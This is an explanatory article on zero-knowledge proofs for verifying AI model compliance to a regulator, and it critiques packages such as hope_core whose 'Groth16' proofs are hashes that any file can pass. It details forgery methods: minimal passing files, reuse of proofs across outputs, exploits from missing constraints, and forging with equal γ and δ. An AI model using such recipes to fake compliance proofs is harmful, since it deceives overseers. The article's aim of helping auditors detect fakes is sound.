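If the prover had answered −24, the division would have left a remainder, so the prover would have had no quotient polynomial to commit to. The commitment and the proof of the polynomial's value are each one group element, whatever the polynomial's degree. Kate and colleagues prove that a prover can't open a commitment to two different values at the same point, under an assumption called t-strong Diffie–Hellman. Roughly, the assumption is that someone who sees the published powers of τ can't compute the group element that hides 1/(τ + c) for any c they choose. This is stronger than assuming that discrete logarithms are hard to compute.

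### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

So far the verifier has had to take part, to supply a random point that the prover couldn't predict. The Fiat–Shamir transformation, which turned Schnorr's protocol into a signature, removes this need here too. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the verifier's next question.

Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru (2019), in *PLONK*, describe a proof system that applies it several times:

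1. The prover commits to the values that enter and leave the multiplications and additions, then hashes these commitments together with the public inputs to get two random numbers.
2. It uses those numbers to build a polynomial showing that repeated values match, commits to it and hashes again.
3. It commits to the quotient, which plays the part of H, and the next hash gives the random point.
4. It states the values of the polynomials at that point. One more hash gives a number that lets it combine the proofs of all these values.

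The verifier recomputes every hash, so a changed commitment brings a new question.

A cheating prover working alone can still keep changing its commitments until the hash produces a point that lets a false proof pass, whereas a live verifier would notice so many attempts. The large field protects against this, because if each attempt succeeds with probability at most 2⁻²³⁴, the probability that any of 2¹⁰⁰ attempts succeeds is at most 2⁻¹³⁴. This argument, too, treats the hash as an ideal random function, and researchers have built protocols that are secure with such a function but insecure with every real hash function.

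### Masking the values

An opened value can reveal the secret weights. From the fixed polynomials, anyone can work out that L(10) = −8w₁ + 9w₂. If the prover reveals that L(10) is −25, an outsider can look for whole-number weights that fit. The solutions for (w₁, w₂) are (2, −1), (11, 7), (−7, −9), and others further from zero. If the outsider expects weights between −6 and 6, only the true pair, (2, −1), fits.

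Plonk prevents this by adding a random multiple of T to each secret polynomial. In the example, the prover picks a random r and replaces L(X) with L(X) + r(X − 1)(X − 2). The extra term is zero at 1 and 2, so both equations still hold, and the prover adjusts H to match. The new polynomial's value at X = 10 is −25 + 72r. Because r is uniformly random in the field, this value is too, so it reveals nothing about the weights. Gabizon and colleagues use nine random numbers in all, because the proof contains commitments and several opened values.

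### Groth16's keys and its pairing equation

Groth16's setup chooses the random point τ in advance and publishes only group elements that hide it, so the prover needs neither questions from a verifier nor a hash to replace them. The setup also picks four other secrets, α, β, γ and δ, and uses all five to make two keys.

The proving key contains hidden powers of τ and an entry for each secret value in the circuit. The entry combines the value's left, right and result polynomials at τ as

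(β × left + α × right + result) / δ.

For w₁ this is β(2 − τ)/δ, because the weight appears only on the left. The key also contains elements that let the prover compute H(τ)T(τ)/δ. The verification key has similar entries for the public values, but divided by γ instead of δ. It also contains elements that hide α, β, γ and δ.

A proof consists of three group elements, A, B and C. Without masking, the numbers hidden in them are

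- A = α + L(τ)
- B = β + R(τ)
- C = (the entries for the secret values, each multiplied by its value and by δ, plus H(τ)T(τ)) / δ

The verifier computes P, the sum of the public values multiplied by their entries in the verification key. It accepts if

A × B = α × β + P × γ + C × δ.

Multiplying out A × B shows why an honest proof passes:

(α + L)(β + R) = αβ + αR + βL + LR.

If the circuit equations hold, LR equals O + HT, so the right side becomes αβ + (βL + αR + O) + HT. The entries in the two keys add up to the group in parentheses.

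In the example of the neuron's two products, suppose the setup had used τ = 10, α = 3 and β = 5. Then L(τ) = −25, R(τ) = 12, O(τ) = −84, and H(τ)T(τ) = −3 × 72 = −216.

| Term | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A × B | The proof: (3 − 25) × (5 + 12) | −374 |
| α × β | The verification key: 3 × 5 | 15 |
| P × γ | The public inputs 3 and 4, which form R: 3 × 12 | 36 |
| C × δ | The weights, the two products and the quotient: 5 × (−25) − 84 − 216 | −425 |

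The last three numbers add up to −374, as they should.

The product α × β forces the prover to include α in A and β in B. The terms βL and αR then appear on the left side, and the prover can balance them only by using the same values in A, B and C. Groth explains that γ and δ stop a cheating prover from using elements meant for one product in another.

To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover picks random r and s, adds rδ to A and sδ to B, and adjusts C by adding As + rB − rsδ. A and B are then uniformly random, and together with the equation they determine C. Groth calls this perfect zero knowledge because even someone with unlimited computing power learns nothing from the three elements except that the statement is true.

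Every public value enters P, so a proof for the inputs 3 and 4 will fail if somebody attaches it to other inputs. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, rely on this property in a Groth16 prototype. The public values identify the agent, the requested action, the policy version and the time, and include a single-use number, so a proof that permits one request doesn't work for another. To block repeats of the same request, the gateway needs a separate record of used numbers.

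Groth's verifier computes three pairings, plus one exponentiation for each public value, however large the circuit is. On BN254, a common curve with a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements, the proof takes 128 bytes. Groth also proved that no system of this general kind can have proofs that consist of a single group element, and left open whether two are enough.

### What the setup must destroy

The simulator used to prove that Groth16 is zero-knowledge works backwards, as Schnorr's does. It has α, β, γ, δ and τ, picks any A and B, and solves the pairing equation for C. With the numbers above, it could pick A = 1 and B = 1. Then C × δ must be 1 − 15 − 36 = −50, so it sets C to −50/δ. The resulting proof passes the check, and the simulator made it without using any weights.

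Anyone who kept the five secrets after the setup could do the same for a false statement. If the company kept them, it could forge a proof that a neuron with an output of 20 obeyed the rule. With A and B picked at random, no analysis could distinguish the forged proof from a real one. This is why people call such a setup trusted and often call the five secrets toxic waste.

If the company ran the setup alone, the regulator would have little reason to believe its proofs. The usual remedy is a ceremony in which many people contribute randomness. The cryptocurrency Zcash used Groth16 for its Sapling system, and ZecHub, a Zcash community wiki, explains that the ceremony is secure if at least one participant follows the procedure and destroys their contribution. A regulator that takes part therefore doesn't have to trust the other participants.

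Groth16 needs a new ceremony for every circuit. The company can change the neuron's weights without a new ceremony because the weights are part of the witness. But adding a second neuron changes the equations, so the old keys no longer work.

### Other proof systems

Plonk doesn't need a new ceremony for each circuit, because one setup serves every circuit up to a fixed size. Anyone can strengthen the setup later by choosing a secret number Δ and turning each published [τⁱ] into [(τΔ)ⁱ], as alinush describes in *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments*. The new secret is τ × Δ, which nobody knows unless all the contributors pool their numbers.

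Plonk also handles repeated values differently. It gives each place where a value appears a number, its position, and checks whether the values survive a swap of positions. Suppose positions 3 and 7 should both hold the product 6. For random β and γ (unrelated to Groth's), the prover must show that

(6 + 3β + γ)(6 + 7β + γ) = (6 + 7β + γ)(6 + 3β + γ),

which is obviously true. If position 7 held 8 instead, the two sides would be (6 + 3β + γ)(8 + 7β + γ) and (6 + 7β + γ)(8 + 3β + γ). They differ by 8β, so the check fails unless β happens to be zero. Plonk makes this comparison for all the positions at once.

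This convenience requires more computation from the prover. Gabizon and colleagues estimated that it performs 1.1 to 3 times as many group exponentiations as in Groth16. The ratio depends on how many additions the circuit contains, because additions require almost no computation in Groth16. They still proved circuits of over a million gates in under 23 seconds on consumer hardware in 2019.

Halo2, a descendant of Plonk, can work without a trusted setup. Its original version replaces KZG with an inner product argument, a commitment method that repeatedly halves the data until a single number remains. The public parameters come from a hash function, and Willems's notes on Halo2 point out that anyone can recompute them, so there is no secret to destroy. Zcash's *Polynomial commitment using inner product argument* explains that the opening shows the polynomial's value and also its maximum degree,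 which the random-point argument relies on. However, the verifier's work grows in proportion to the size of the polynomial, according to Feist (2021). Halo reduces the average work by combining many openings into one, but this doesn't help someone who wants to check a single proof.

You can't tell from a system's name how it was set up, though. The original Halo2 doesn't need a ceremony, but Ganescu and Passerat-Palmbach note that EZKL, a popular tool for proving neural networks, runs Halo2 with KZG commitments, which do. A regulator that receives an EZKL proof therefore has to ask who ran the ceremony.

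STARKs use only hash functions. The prover evaluates its polynomials at many points and publishes a Merkle root of the results. The verifier picks random positions, or they are derived from a hash, and the prover reveals the values there with the hashes that connect them to the root. The prover must also show that the values come from a polynomial of low degree, which it does by folding the polynomial in half several times. For example, it can split 5 − 3X into 5 and −3 and combine them using a random number such as 2, which gives 5 + 2 × (−3) = −1. The verifier checks a sample of positions in each round of folding. These values and hashes make the proof large, typically tens to hundreds of kilobytes.

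Sumcheck systems reduce a claim about a large sum to a claim about one value at a random point, which suits the matrix products in neural networks. The sumcheck itself needs no cryptographic assumption, but the prover must still commit to its secret values, so setup and security depend on the commitment method. Hyrax, designed by Wahby, Tzialla and colleagues, has no trusted setup. Its proofs grow with the circuit's depth, the logarithm of its width, and the square root of the witness size.

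| System | Setup | Proof size | Verifier's work | Main assumptions | Secure against quantum computers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Secret, new for each circuit | 3 group elements, 128 bytes on BN254 | 3 pairings, plus 1 exponentiation per public value | Pairing groups resist attack, and somebody destroyed their share of the secrets | No |
| Plonk with KZG | Secret, shared by all circuits up to a fixed size | 9 group elements and 7 field elements, 512 bytes on BN254 | 2 pairings and 18 exponentiations | As for Groth16, and the hash behaves like a random function | No |
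| Halo2 with inner products | No secret | Grows with the logarithm of the circuit size | Grows in proportion to circuit size | Discrete logarithms are hard, and the hash behaves like a random function | No |
| STARKs | No secret | Tens to hundreds of kilobytes | Grows slowly with circuit size | The hash resists attack and behaves like a random function | No known attack |
| Hyrax (sumcheck) | No secret | Grows with depth and the square root of witness size | Grows more slowly than the circuit for repeated computations | Discrete logarithms are hard, and the hash behaves like a random function | No |

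(The sizes for Plonk are for the version with the faster prover. A slower version saves two group elements.)

A large quantum computer could calculate discrete logarithms with Shor's algorithm. Someone who had one could recover τ and the other secrets from Groth16's published keys, then forge proofs. They couldn't learn the weights from older Groth16 proofs, because the proofs' zero knowledge doesn't depend on limits to computing power. But once such machines existed, a regulator checking an old proof would need independent evidence of when the company made it, because the company could have forged it recently. Sumcheck systems can avoid the problem by using hash-based commitments, as STARKs do.

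### What an outsider knows about the neuron

Suppose the company sends a Groth16 proof for the complete circuit, including the fingerprint equations, and the pairing equation balances. The regulator and anyone else who runs the check then learn that whoever made the proof knew two weights that match the fingerprint and give an output from 0 to 10 on the inputs 3 and 4 with bias 5. They don't learn that the output was 7 or that the weights were 2 and −1.

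They can still draw conclusions from the statement itself. The total was at most 10, so 3w₁ + 4w₂ is at most 5, and the four digits allowed for n mean that it is also at least −20. If the company proves the rule for many other inputs, each proof adds another pair of limits, and together they may narrow down the weights considerably. Zero knowledge doesn't prevent this, because each limit follows from a claim the company chose to make public.

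The conclusion about 3w₁ + 4w₂ also assumes that the weights are small integers. The circuit works modulo p, where one huge number acts as one third because three times that number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. A few more equations can exclude such values by restricting the weights' digits.

The regulator also relies on other assumptions. The circuit and the verifier's software must be free of mistakes, nobody must be able to find two sets of weights with the same fingerprint, and the pairing group must resist attack. Groth's proof of soundness covers only attackers who use the group's ordinary operations and don't exploit how a particular curve represents its elements. He accepted this limit partly because Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs had ruled out basing proofs this short on standard assumptions. By common estimates, breaking BN254 would take around 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so a break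 in the curve is a much more realistic worry than an unlucky random point.

Finally, at least one participant in the setup must have destroyed their secret. Otherwise the company could have collected all the secrets and forged the proof.

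## What a simulated proof checks, and why it guarantees nothing

Groth16's guarantee depends on the pairing equation. A developer can make a simulated proof by leaving that equation out and keeping everything around it, including the three proof elements, the public values, the two keys and a function called "verify". The simulated proof usually looks right in a demonstration, because people demonstrate software on true claims.

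Some programs simulate a proof by filling it with hashes, some run a computation without proving it, and some check the circuit equations without producing a proof. Signed records and projected performance figures can also be mistaken for working proofs.

### A package that promises mathematical proof

The Hope Genome project publishes hope_core, an open-source package for holding AI systems to a list of written rules. The file that generates its proofs, *Zero-Knowledge SNARK Proofs for Diamond*, opens with the claim that "Every output comes with mathematical proof of compliance". According to the diagram below that claim, the verifier learns only that the output complies with the rules.

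Suppose the rule is "Pay at most 500" and an agent's output is "Pay 600". The package first turns the rule into a circuit by hashing the rule's text, discarding the hash and writing a single equation, x × (1 − x) = 0, where x is 1 if the output complied and 0 if it didn't. Both values satisfy the equation, so a prover could satisfy it while admitting that the output broke the rule. The circuit doesn't compute x from the payment or contain the number 500.

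The first rule's equation is even weaker because it is always true. The package stores the constant 1 at position 0 in its list of values, but it also numbers the rules from 0, so the first rule's x has the same position. The equation becomes 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.

This makes no difference to the proof, because the code that makes the proof uses the circuit only to report how many equations it has. It builds the three Groth16 elements with SHA-256, a standard hash function:

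1. For A, it hashes a label, the text of the output, the hash of the rules and the bytes of the proving key. It writes the 32-byte result twice, which gives 64 bytes.
2. For B, it hashes another label and A, and writes the result four times, which gives 128 bytes.
3. For C, it hashes a third label and B, and writes the result twice.

The total is 256 bytes, the size of an uncompressed Groth16 proof on BN254, and the package labels the proof "Groth16" and "BN254". Anyone who looks at the bytes can see that the label is wrong. The two halves of A should be the coordinates of a point on the curve y² = x³ + 3, and at most three points on that curve have equal coordinates.

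This code never tests the output against the rule, so it makes a proof for "Pay 600" exactly as it does for "Pay 400".

The verifier then accepts the proof if

- its version number is 1,
- its rule hash matches the hash of the verifier's own list of rules,
- it is recent enough (the package's tests allow 300 seconds),
- A, B and C each contain at least one byte that isn't zero, and
- the hash of the output contains at least one byte that isn't zero.

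According to a comment in Hope Genome's code, this check is a "simplified simulation," and a real implementation would compute the pairings at this point. The verifier stores a verification key but never reads it. The code also never returns the error it defines for a failed pairing check.

A cheat can therefore forge a proof without running the package's proving code. A file will pass if it has the right version, the right rule hash, the current time, any output hash, and the single byte 1 for each of A, B and C. The cheat can copy the rule hash from an earlier proof.

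The verifier also never receives the output, so a proof made for "Pay 400" still passes when somebody attaches it to "Pay 600". A careful user could hash the output and compare the result with the hash in the file, but a cheat can put the hash of "Pay 600" there, because the verifier doesn't check that the hash fits A, B and C.

According to a comment in Hope Genome, the proving key must stay secret because a leak would allow fake proofs. This suggests a misunderstanding of Groth16, where the proving key is public. Fake proofs become possible if someone learns the five secret numbers used to generate that key.

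There is no sign of a later version that fixes this. The package's Python edition (Hope Genome, 2026) dates version 2.5.0 to 3 January 2026 and still presented it as new in May. The documentation site docs.rs still listed 2.5.0 as the latest version in April. Máté's *hope_core 2.5.0* lists the libraries its code depends on, including one for SHA-256 and two for Curve25519, an elliptic curve that suits signatures but has no practical pairing. None of the listed libraries computes pairings or makes zk-SNARKs.

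### Why real Groth16 code wouldn't repair it

If Hope Genome replaced the hashes with a real Groth16 prover and the list of simple checks with the pairing equation, the file with three single bytes would fail. But the circuit would still contain only x × (1 − x) = 0, so a valid proof would show only that the prover knows a number equal to 0 or 1. Anyone can supply such a number, so the company could still make a proof for "Pay 600".

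The proof might not be tied to a particular output. The package treats the rule hash, the output hash and the time as public values, but none of them appears in an equation. Their entries in Groth16's verification key are therefore zero, and the verifier will accept the same proof with any output hash. Some libraries prevent this by adding dummy equations, which would tie the proof to one output hash but wouldn't test whether that output obeyed the rule.

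Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, whose prototype does use Groth16, define a relation with the parts that hope_core's circuit lacks. It accepts a request from an agent only if four conditions hold together:

- the prover knows the secret key behind the agent's public identifier,
- the private details of the request match a public commitment,
- the circumstances, such as the session or the level of risk, match another public commitment, and
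- the policy, applied to all the private data, returns 1.

The first condition stops one agent from using another's proof, and the second stops a proof that one request satisfied the policy from authorising a different action. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge that their prototype doesn't yet implement the commitment to the circumstances, so even a working Groth16 system may not prove everything in its formal description.

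To repair hope_core, a developer would have to write equations that hash the output, compare the result with the public hash and apply the rule to the output. For "Pay at most 500", the last step is a range check. But nobody can write equations that apply "Do no harm", which is the rule in most of the package's tests.

### Development modes that issue fake receipts

Writing circuit equations by hand is slow, so many developers use a zkVM, a virtual machine that produces a proof that it ran a program correctly. The company could run its filter on one. Generating the proof takes much longer than running the program, and some zkVMs let developers skip the proof during development.

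RISC Zero, which makes one of these machines, calls its proofs receipts. A receipt contains the program's public outputs and evidence that they are correct. RISC Zero's *dev-mode* explains that if a developer sets RISC0_DEV_MODE, an environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start), the machine runs the program without proving anything and issues a fake receipt. The public outputs in the fake receipt are real if the developer was honest, but it contains no evidence that they are correct. RISC Zero's *Struct FakeReceipt* shows that its only field holds the claim. RISC Zero says that such a receipt isn't valid and isn't a meaningful attestation.

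A RISC Zero verifier rejects fake receipts unless it is itself in development mode. The regulator is therefore safe from them if it runs its own verifier with the variable unset, but not if the company runs the verifier, for example behind a web page where the regulator uploads a receipt and sees a green tick.

Somebody might also leave the variable set by accident. Developers can guard against this by building their software with an option called disable-dev-mode, which makes the software stop with an error if the variable is set. According to RISC Zero's *risc0-zkvm-3.0.4*, the option exists because a misplaced variable could otherwise break the system's security. But it is off by default, so developers have to know to turn it on.

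SP1, a zkVM from the company Succinct, has a similar tool called the *Mock Prover*, which runs the program and records its real public outputs but leaves the encoded proof empty. For the Plonk and Groth16 formats, the mock verifier compares the program's key and the public outputs with values stored in the file, but it accepts everything in SP1's other formats.

SP1's tests can make its mock Plonk and Groth16 checks look stronger than they are. One test makes a mock proof for a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers and confirms that it fails verification with the key of a "hello world" program. Another replaces the public outputs with the bytes DE AD BE EF and confirms that verification fails, because the hash of the outputs no longer matches the stored one. These tests are good at catching mistakes. But anyone can compute that hash, so someone who replaced the outputs to cheat could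 also replace the stored hash, and the mock verifier would accept the file. With a real proof, they would also have to satisfy a pairing equation.

### Checking the equations without making a proof

Halo2 also has a tool called MockProver, but it works differently from SP1's. Zcash's *Developer tools* describes it as a way to debug a circuit and test it with little computation. The developer supplies the private and public values, as for a real proof. The tool then tests every circuit equation directly and reports any that fail.

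In the neuron example, MockProver would catch a cheat who wrote the total of 20 as 0 − (−20), because the equation for the digits of n would fail. Unlike the other stand-ins, it tests the claim, so if the circuit is right, the values for a false claim won't pass.

Only someone who has the witness can run the test. The regulator would need the model's weights to run it, and if the company were willing to share those, nobody would need a zero-knowledge proof. Without the weights, the regulator has to trust the company's claim that the test passed. *Dev Tooling*, a chapter in an online course on Halo2, warns developers not to treat a pass as a proof, because MockProver skips every commitment. For the same reason, a pass doesn't guarantee that the real prover will work.

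The test engine in gnark, another library for building circuits, does even less of the real process. According to Consensys, it runs the circuit's instructions as ordinary Go code, without generating the equations. The company recommends this for faster development.

### Signatures, logs and figures for systems nobody has built

Some of the cryptography in hope_core is real. Hope Genome's *Crate _hope_core*, an overview of the package, describes "cryptographic proofs" of an agent's actions, which are records signed with Ed25519, a widely used relative of Schnorr's signature scheme. The package also keeps a blockchain-style log, where each entry typically includes a hash of the one before. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, and a change to one old log entry would be detectable because the later hashes would no longer match.

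Neither the signature nor the log shows that an action obeyed a rule. If the company signs the record "Payment of 600: complied with policy", the signature shows that someone with the company's key signed those words. It is valid even if the record is false. The log preserves the false record, and the company can rewrite the whole log later unless an outsider has kept a recent hash.

Hope Genome lists an attacker with full control of the system among the threats the package doesn't protect against. A company that runs the package on its own machines always has that control. Signed logs still have some value to a regulator, because a company can't easily deny making a false record that it signed. An earlier release, *hope_core 1.7.0*, more modestly described its records as making attacks detectable rather than impossible, which is roughly what signatures and logs can do against outsiders.

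Performance figures can also mislead by making a design look like a working system. *AZR* (Virani, 2026) proposes a system that assesses the risk of each query to an AI model and then picks one of three ways to verify the answer: secure hardware, a waiting period in which others can challenge the result, or a zero-knowledge proof. For BERT-Base, a small language model, the paper gives an average blockchain fee 61% lower than if every query had a zero-knowledge proof. For LLaMA-7B, a larger model, it gives a figure of 80% of queries finishing in under five seconds.

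Virani says that several of these figures are projections from other people's benchmarks and that a complete prototype is still to come. The 80% is also easy to misread, because the evaluation assumed that queries divide 40/40/20, and the fast 80% are presumably those that get no zero-knowledge proof. Virani writes that proving a model of that size still takes hours. The evaluation of the Aegis Protocol also relies on figures that weren't measured, since it drew its proof times from a probability distribution. Such figures can help a team plan, but they can't show that a verifier rejects false claims, because there is no verifier to test.

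### Why a demonstration doesn't reveal the difference

A verifier that accepts every file, including an empty one, is complete because it accepts every true claim. It is zero-knowledge because an empty file reveals nothing beyond the claim, and no proof system can be more succinct. It lacks only soundness, since it also accepts false claims, and nobody will notice this in a demonstration that uses only true ones.

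This verifier accepts every false claim too. So does hope_core's, provided that the cheat fills in the version, rule hash and time correctly.

| Stand-in | Complete? | Sound? | Zero-knowledge? | Succinct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hope_core's hashes | Yes | No, anyone can write a file that passes | Yes, though the public output hash can give away the output | Yes, 256 bytes |
| RISC Zero's fake receipt, with the verifier in development mode | Yes | No | Yes, it holds only the claim | Yes |
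| SP1's mock proof, with the mock verifier | Yes | No, it catches only accidental mismatches | Yes, the proof is empty | Yes |
| Halo2's MockProver | Yes | Only for the person who runs it | No, it needs the whole witness | No, it tests every equation |
| Ed25519 signature on a record | Yes | Only for the claim that the key holder signed | Depends on what the record contains | Yes, 64 bytes |

The first three stand-ins are trivially zero-knowledge, because nobody needs the weights to make their proofs and so the proofs contain no information about them. A full proof is remarkable because the prover needs the weights to make it, yet it doesn't reveal them.

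Even so, hope_core can reveal more than it is supposed to. It hashes the output without adding randomness, so anyone can identify a short answer, such as "approved" or "refused", by hashing each possibility and comparing the results.

An ordinary verifier rejects all of RISC Zero's fake receipts, including those for true claims. This is how a simulated proof should fail, because no false claim gets through and a developer who forgets to turn on the real prover will find out immediately.

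Unlike the others, MockProver can detect a false claim, but the person checking has to see every secret and repeat the whole computation. A full proof can also detect a false claim, but like the empty file, it keeps the secrets private and takes little time to check.

### What simulation is good for

Making a real proof for every test run would take too long. Generating a thousand of the fairness certificates that Yadav and colleagues timed, for example, would take more than 19 hours. Succinct's *Recommended Workflow* therefore advises developers to run their SP1 programs without proofs while they are still changing the code. RISC Zero's *Options for Proof Generation* recommends development mode for the same stage and real proving afterward.

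At this stage, running a mock proof through the whole system will expose faults such as the company's software sending the threshold in the wrong field, using last month's key or losing the public outputs on the way to the regulator. MockProver can also find faults in the circuit. For example, testing the neuron with a total of −30 would show that four digits are too few before any customer found out.

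Whether a stand-in is harmless depends largely on how it is labeled. EXOCHAIN, another open-source project, has published a package whose proofs use hashes in place of points on a curve, much as hope_core's do. But EXOCHAIN's *Crate exo_proofs* carries the warning "NOT PRODUCTION CRYPTOGRAPHY", and the package's functions return an error instead of a fake proof unless the developer switches on a feature called unaudited-pedagogical-proofs.

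Hope Genome also discloses that its proofs are simulations, but only in source code comments. The proofs are labelled "Groth16", and the verifier returns the same "true" that a real one would. A regulator who never reads the source would have no warning.

### Checks that an outsider can run

A regulator can catch most simulated proofs without knowing much cryptography. A well-made one can pass some of the following checks, so the regulator should do all of them.

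1. Attach a valid proof to an output that breaks the rule. The regulator should also replace any plain hash of the old output in the file, because SP1's mock verifier would notice a mismatch there. A verifier for a full proof will reject the result, whereas hope_core's will accept it. Asking the company's software to make a proof for a forbidden output is a weaker test. The software may refuse because of an ordinary "if" statement, which a cheat could delete.

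2. Change one byte of the proof. In Groth16, a random change will almost certainly produce something that isn't a point on the curve or that breaks the pairing equation. hope_core accepts the altered proof, and SP1's mock proof has no bytes to change. But even a rejection isn't conclusive. If hope_core's verifier recomputed B from A and C from B, it would notice most altered bytes, yet a cheat could still choose any A and calculate the other two.

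3. Replace the verification key with the key for another circuit. The proof should now fail. Since SP1's mock verifier can pass this test too, somebody should also find the line in the source code where the key enters the verification equation. For Groth16, the program must also include code that computes pairings.

4. Ask for the circuit. The number of equations is a useful first clue. hope_core reports one for each rule, while a circuit needs a few hundred just to compute a Poseidon fingerprint of two weights. The regulator must then confirm that the verification key belongs to the published circuit, which for Groth16 means checking the records of the setup ceremony. Without the circuit, a perfectly valid proof might show only that somebody knows a 0 or a 1.

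5. Find out whether development mode is off. For RISC Zero, the regulator can build its own verifier with disable-dev-mode. For SP1, it should check the variable SP1_PROVER, which can select what SP1 describes as "a mock prover that does not prove anything". At least one older release has another switch, SP1_DEV, which makes Plonk proofs with a smaller circuit, and SP1 warns developers not to enable it in production. Finally, the regulator can make a fake receipt on a separate machine in development mode and give it to the verifier that it plans to use, which should reject it.

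## How a real proof can still accept a false claim

A company can use real cryptography throughout and still prove a false claim. The cause is often a small mistake, such as leaving one equation out of the circuit.

### One equation short

If the bias of the neuron in the earlier example is raised from 5 to 10, the total becomes 6 − 4 + 10 = 12. The output is then 12, which breaks the rule that it must be at most 10. The margin is 10 − 12 = −2, which is p − 2 in the field. Four binary digits can't express a number above 15, so the range check on the margin fails and the company can't make a proof.

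Suppose the developer wrote the margin as 10 − y = m but forgot to split m into digits. The company sets m to p − 2, and all the remaining equations hold. This produces a valid Groth16 proof, which the regulator will take to mean that the output was at most 10.

A real proof can accept a false claim if just one of the 20 equations is missing. If nothing forces the digit m₀ to be 0 or 1, the company can set it to −2 and the other three digits to 0, and the digits still add up to the margin of −2. Using too many digits also breaks the check. Modulo 23, −2 is 21, which is 16 + 4 + 1, so a five-digit check accepts it, along with every other number in the field. On BN254, a 254-digit check also accepts every number in the field.

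The developer can fix this circuit's defect by adding the missing equations and making new keys, after which the false claim fails. Adding equations to hope_core's hashes would not help, because its verifier doesn't check any equations.

Ordinary tests tend to miss these defects because they run an honest prover. In Circom, a popular language for writing circuits, the symbol = gives a variable a value, while <== also adds an equation that forces every prover to use that value. *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, by the audit firm zkSecurity, describes a line in a widely used Circom library that had = where it needed <==. The honest program still computed the right value, but a cheat could change the program and supply any other. This 2019 bug could have let a thief empty Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from.

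### How often people find such faults

*SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collects 141 security flaws in systems that use SNARKs. The reports date from 2018 to 2024 and come from 107 security audits, 16 public disclosures and the bug trackers of popular projects.

| Where the flaw was | Flaws | Flaws that broke soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 99 | 94 |
| Proof system | 23 | 17 |
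| Application around the proof | 13 | 11 |
| Compiler and related tools | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 141 | 124 |

Nearly all the circuit flaws consisted of missing or weak equations. In 34 cases the developer had mistranslated the intended logic, in 25 the circuit didn't restrict its inputs, and in 14 the code assigned a value without checking it, as in the Circom library.

A regulator can't use these counts to estimate how likely a given circuit is to be faulty, because nobody counted the sound circuits. Many of the reports also lacked a working exploit, so some of the flaws may be harmless in practice. But only 3 of the 141 flaws leaked secrets, while 124 could let a false claim through. A company that deploys a flawed proof system is therefore much more likely to mislead the regulator than to reveal its weights.

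A missing equation can also go unnoticed for years. Orchard, a part of the cryptocurrency Zcash that hides payments, lacked one from May 2022 until June 2026. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) explain in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that Hornby found the flaw on 29 May 2026 while reviewing the circuit with Opus 4.8, an AI model Anthropic had released the day before. According to BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026), the circuit multiplied a copy of a curve point by a secret number but never required the copy to match the original. The equivalent in the neuron would be to use 6 for u in the product and some other number for u in the total.

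Hornby and the model wrote an exploit that created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. However, according to The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply*, the Zcash Foundation says an attacker could have spent coins twice within Orchard but couldn't have increased the total supply.

Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anybody exploited the flaw before Hornby found it. They can't confirm this cryptographically, because a forged proof hides its witness as well as an honest one does. A regulator that found a similar flaw in the filter's circuit would have the same doubt about every old proof. It could ask the company to prove the old answers again with a repaired circuit, but the company could do this only if it had kept the answers, the weights and the randomness used in the commitments.

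### Keys that let a cheat forge proofs

Even a correct circuit gives no protection if its keys are bad. Groth16's verifier accepts a proof if

A × B = α × β + P × γ + C × δ,

where P comes from the public values. If γ and δ are equal, a cheat can set A to α, B to β and C to −P. The last two terms then cancel, and the equation holds for any statement at all. With α = 3, β = 5 and P = 36, as in the earlier example, and with γ and δ both equal to 1, the check becomes 3 × 5 = 15 + 36 − 36. The cheat doesn't need to know α or β, because the verification key contains the group elements that hide them.

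This has happened in deployed systems. The tool snarkjs creates Groth16 keys in which γ and δ have the same placeholder value, and the developer is supposed to run a further command that randomises δ. According to zkSecurity, two blockchain projects, Veil and Foom, never ran it. In February 2026 an attacker emptied one of Veil's pools by making 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ether, each with a forged proof. Friendly hackers got to Foom before attackers did and removed about $1.4 million worth of tokens for safekeeping.

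When Chaliasos and colleagues wrote their survey, nobody had publicly reported a malicious attack of this kind. zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* calls Veil the first known such attack on a live zero-knowledge protocol.

A regulator can easily compare γ and δ in the verification key, but this only catches careless mistakes. If the company runs the last command by itself, δ looks random to everyone else, but the company knows how it relates to γ and can forge a proof by setting C to −P × γ/δ. The forgery works even if hundreds of people took part in the earlier phase of the ceremony, which many circuits can share. So the regulator, or someone it trusts, also has to contribute to the last phase.

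Even if every contributor is honest, a setup can be unsafe because the procedure itself is wrong. Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer who later helped design Plonk, found such a mistake in Zcash's original setup on 1 March 2018 (Hackett, 2019, *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*). The setup had produced some extra elements. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019), a cheater could use them to bypass a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another.

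The Electric Coin Company, which employed Gabizon, says an attacker could have created fake coins undetected. An upgrade fixed the flaw on 28 October 2018, and the company disclosed it in February 2019. As with Orchard, nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw.

### Challenges that leave out part of the statement

If the hash that produces the challenges leaves out a value that the verifier later uses, a cheating prover can see the challenges and then choose that value.

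Suppose the verifier multiplies the neuron's two public inputs by the challenges 2 and 5, adds the results, and compares the sum with a number in the proof. The inputs 3 and 4 give 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26, and the inputs 8 and 2 also give 2 × 8 + 5 × 2 = 26. If the challenges don't depend on the inputs, the company can make a valid proof for 3 and 4 and attach it to 8 and 2. With the original bias of 5, the neuron's output for 8 and 2 is 16 − 2 + 5 = 19, which breaks the rule. If the prover had to include the inputs in the hash that produces the challenges, changing the inputs would change the challenges, and the two sums would almost certainly differ.

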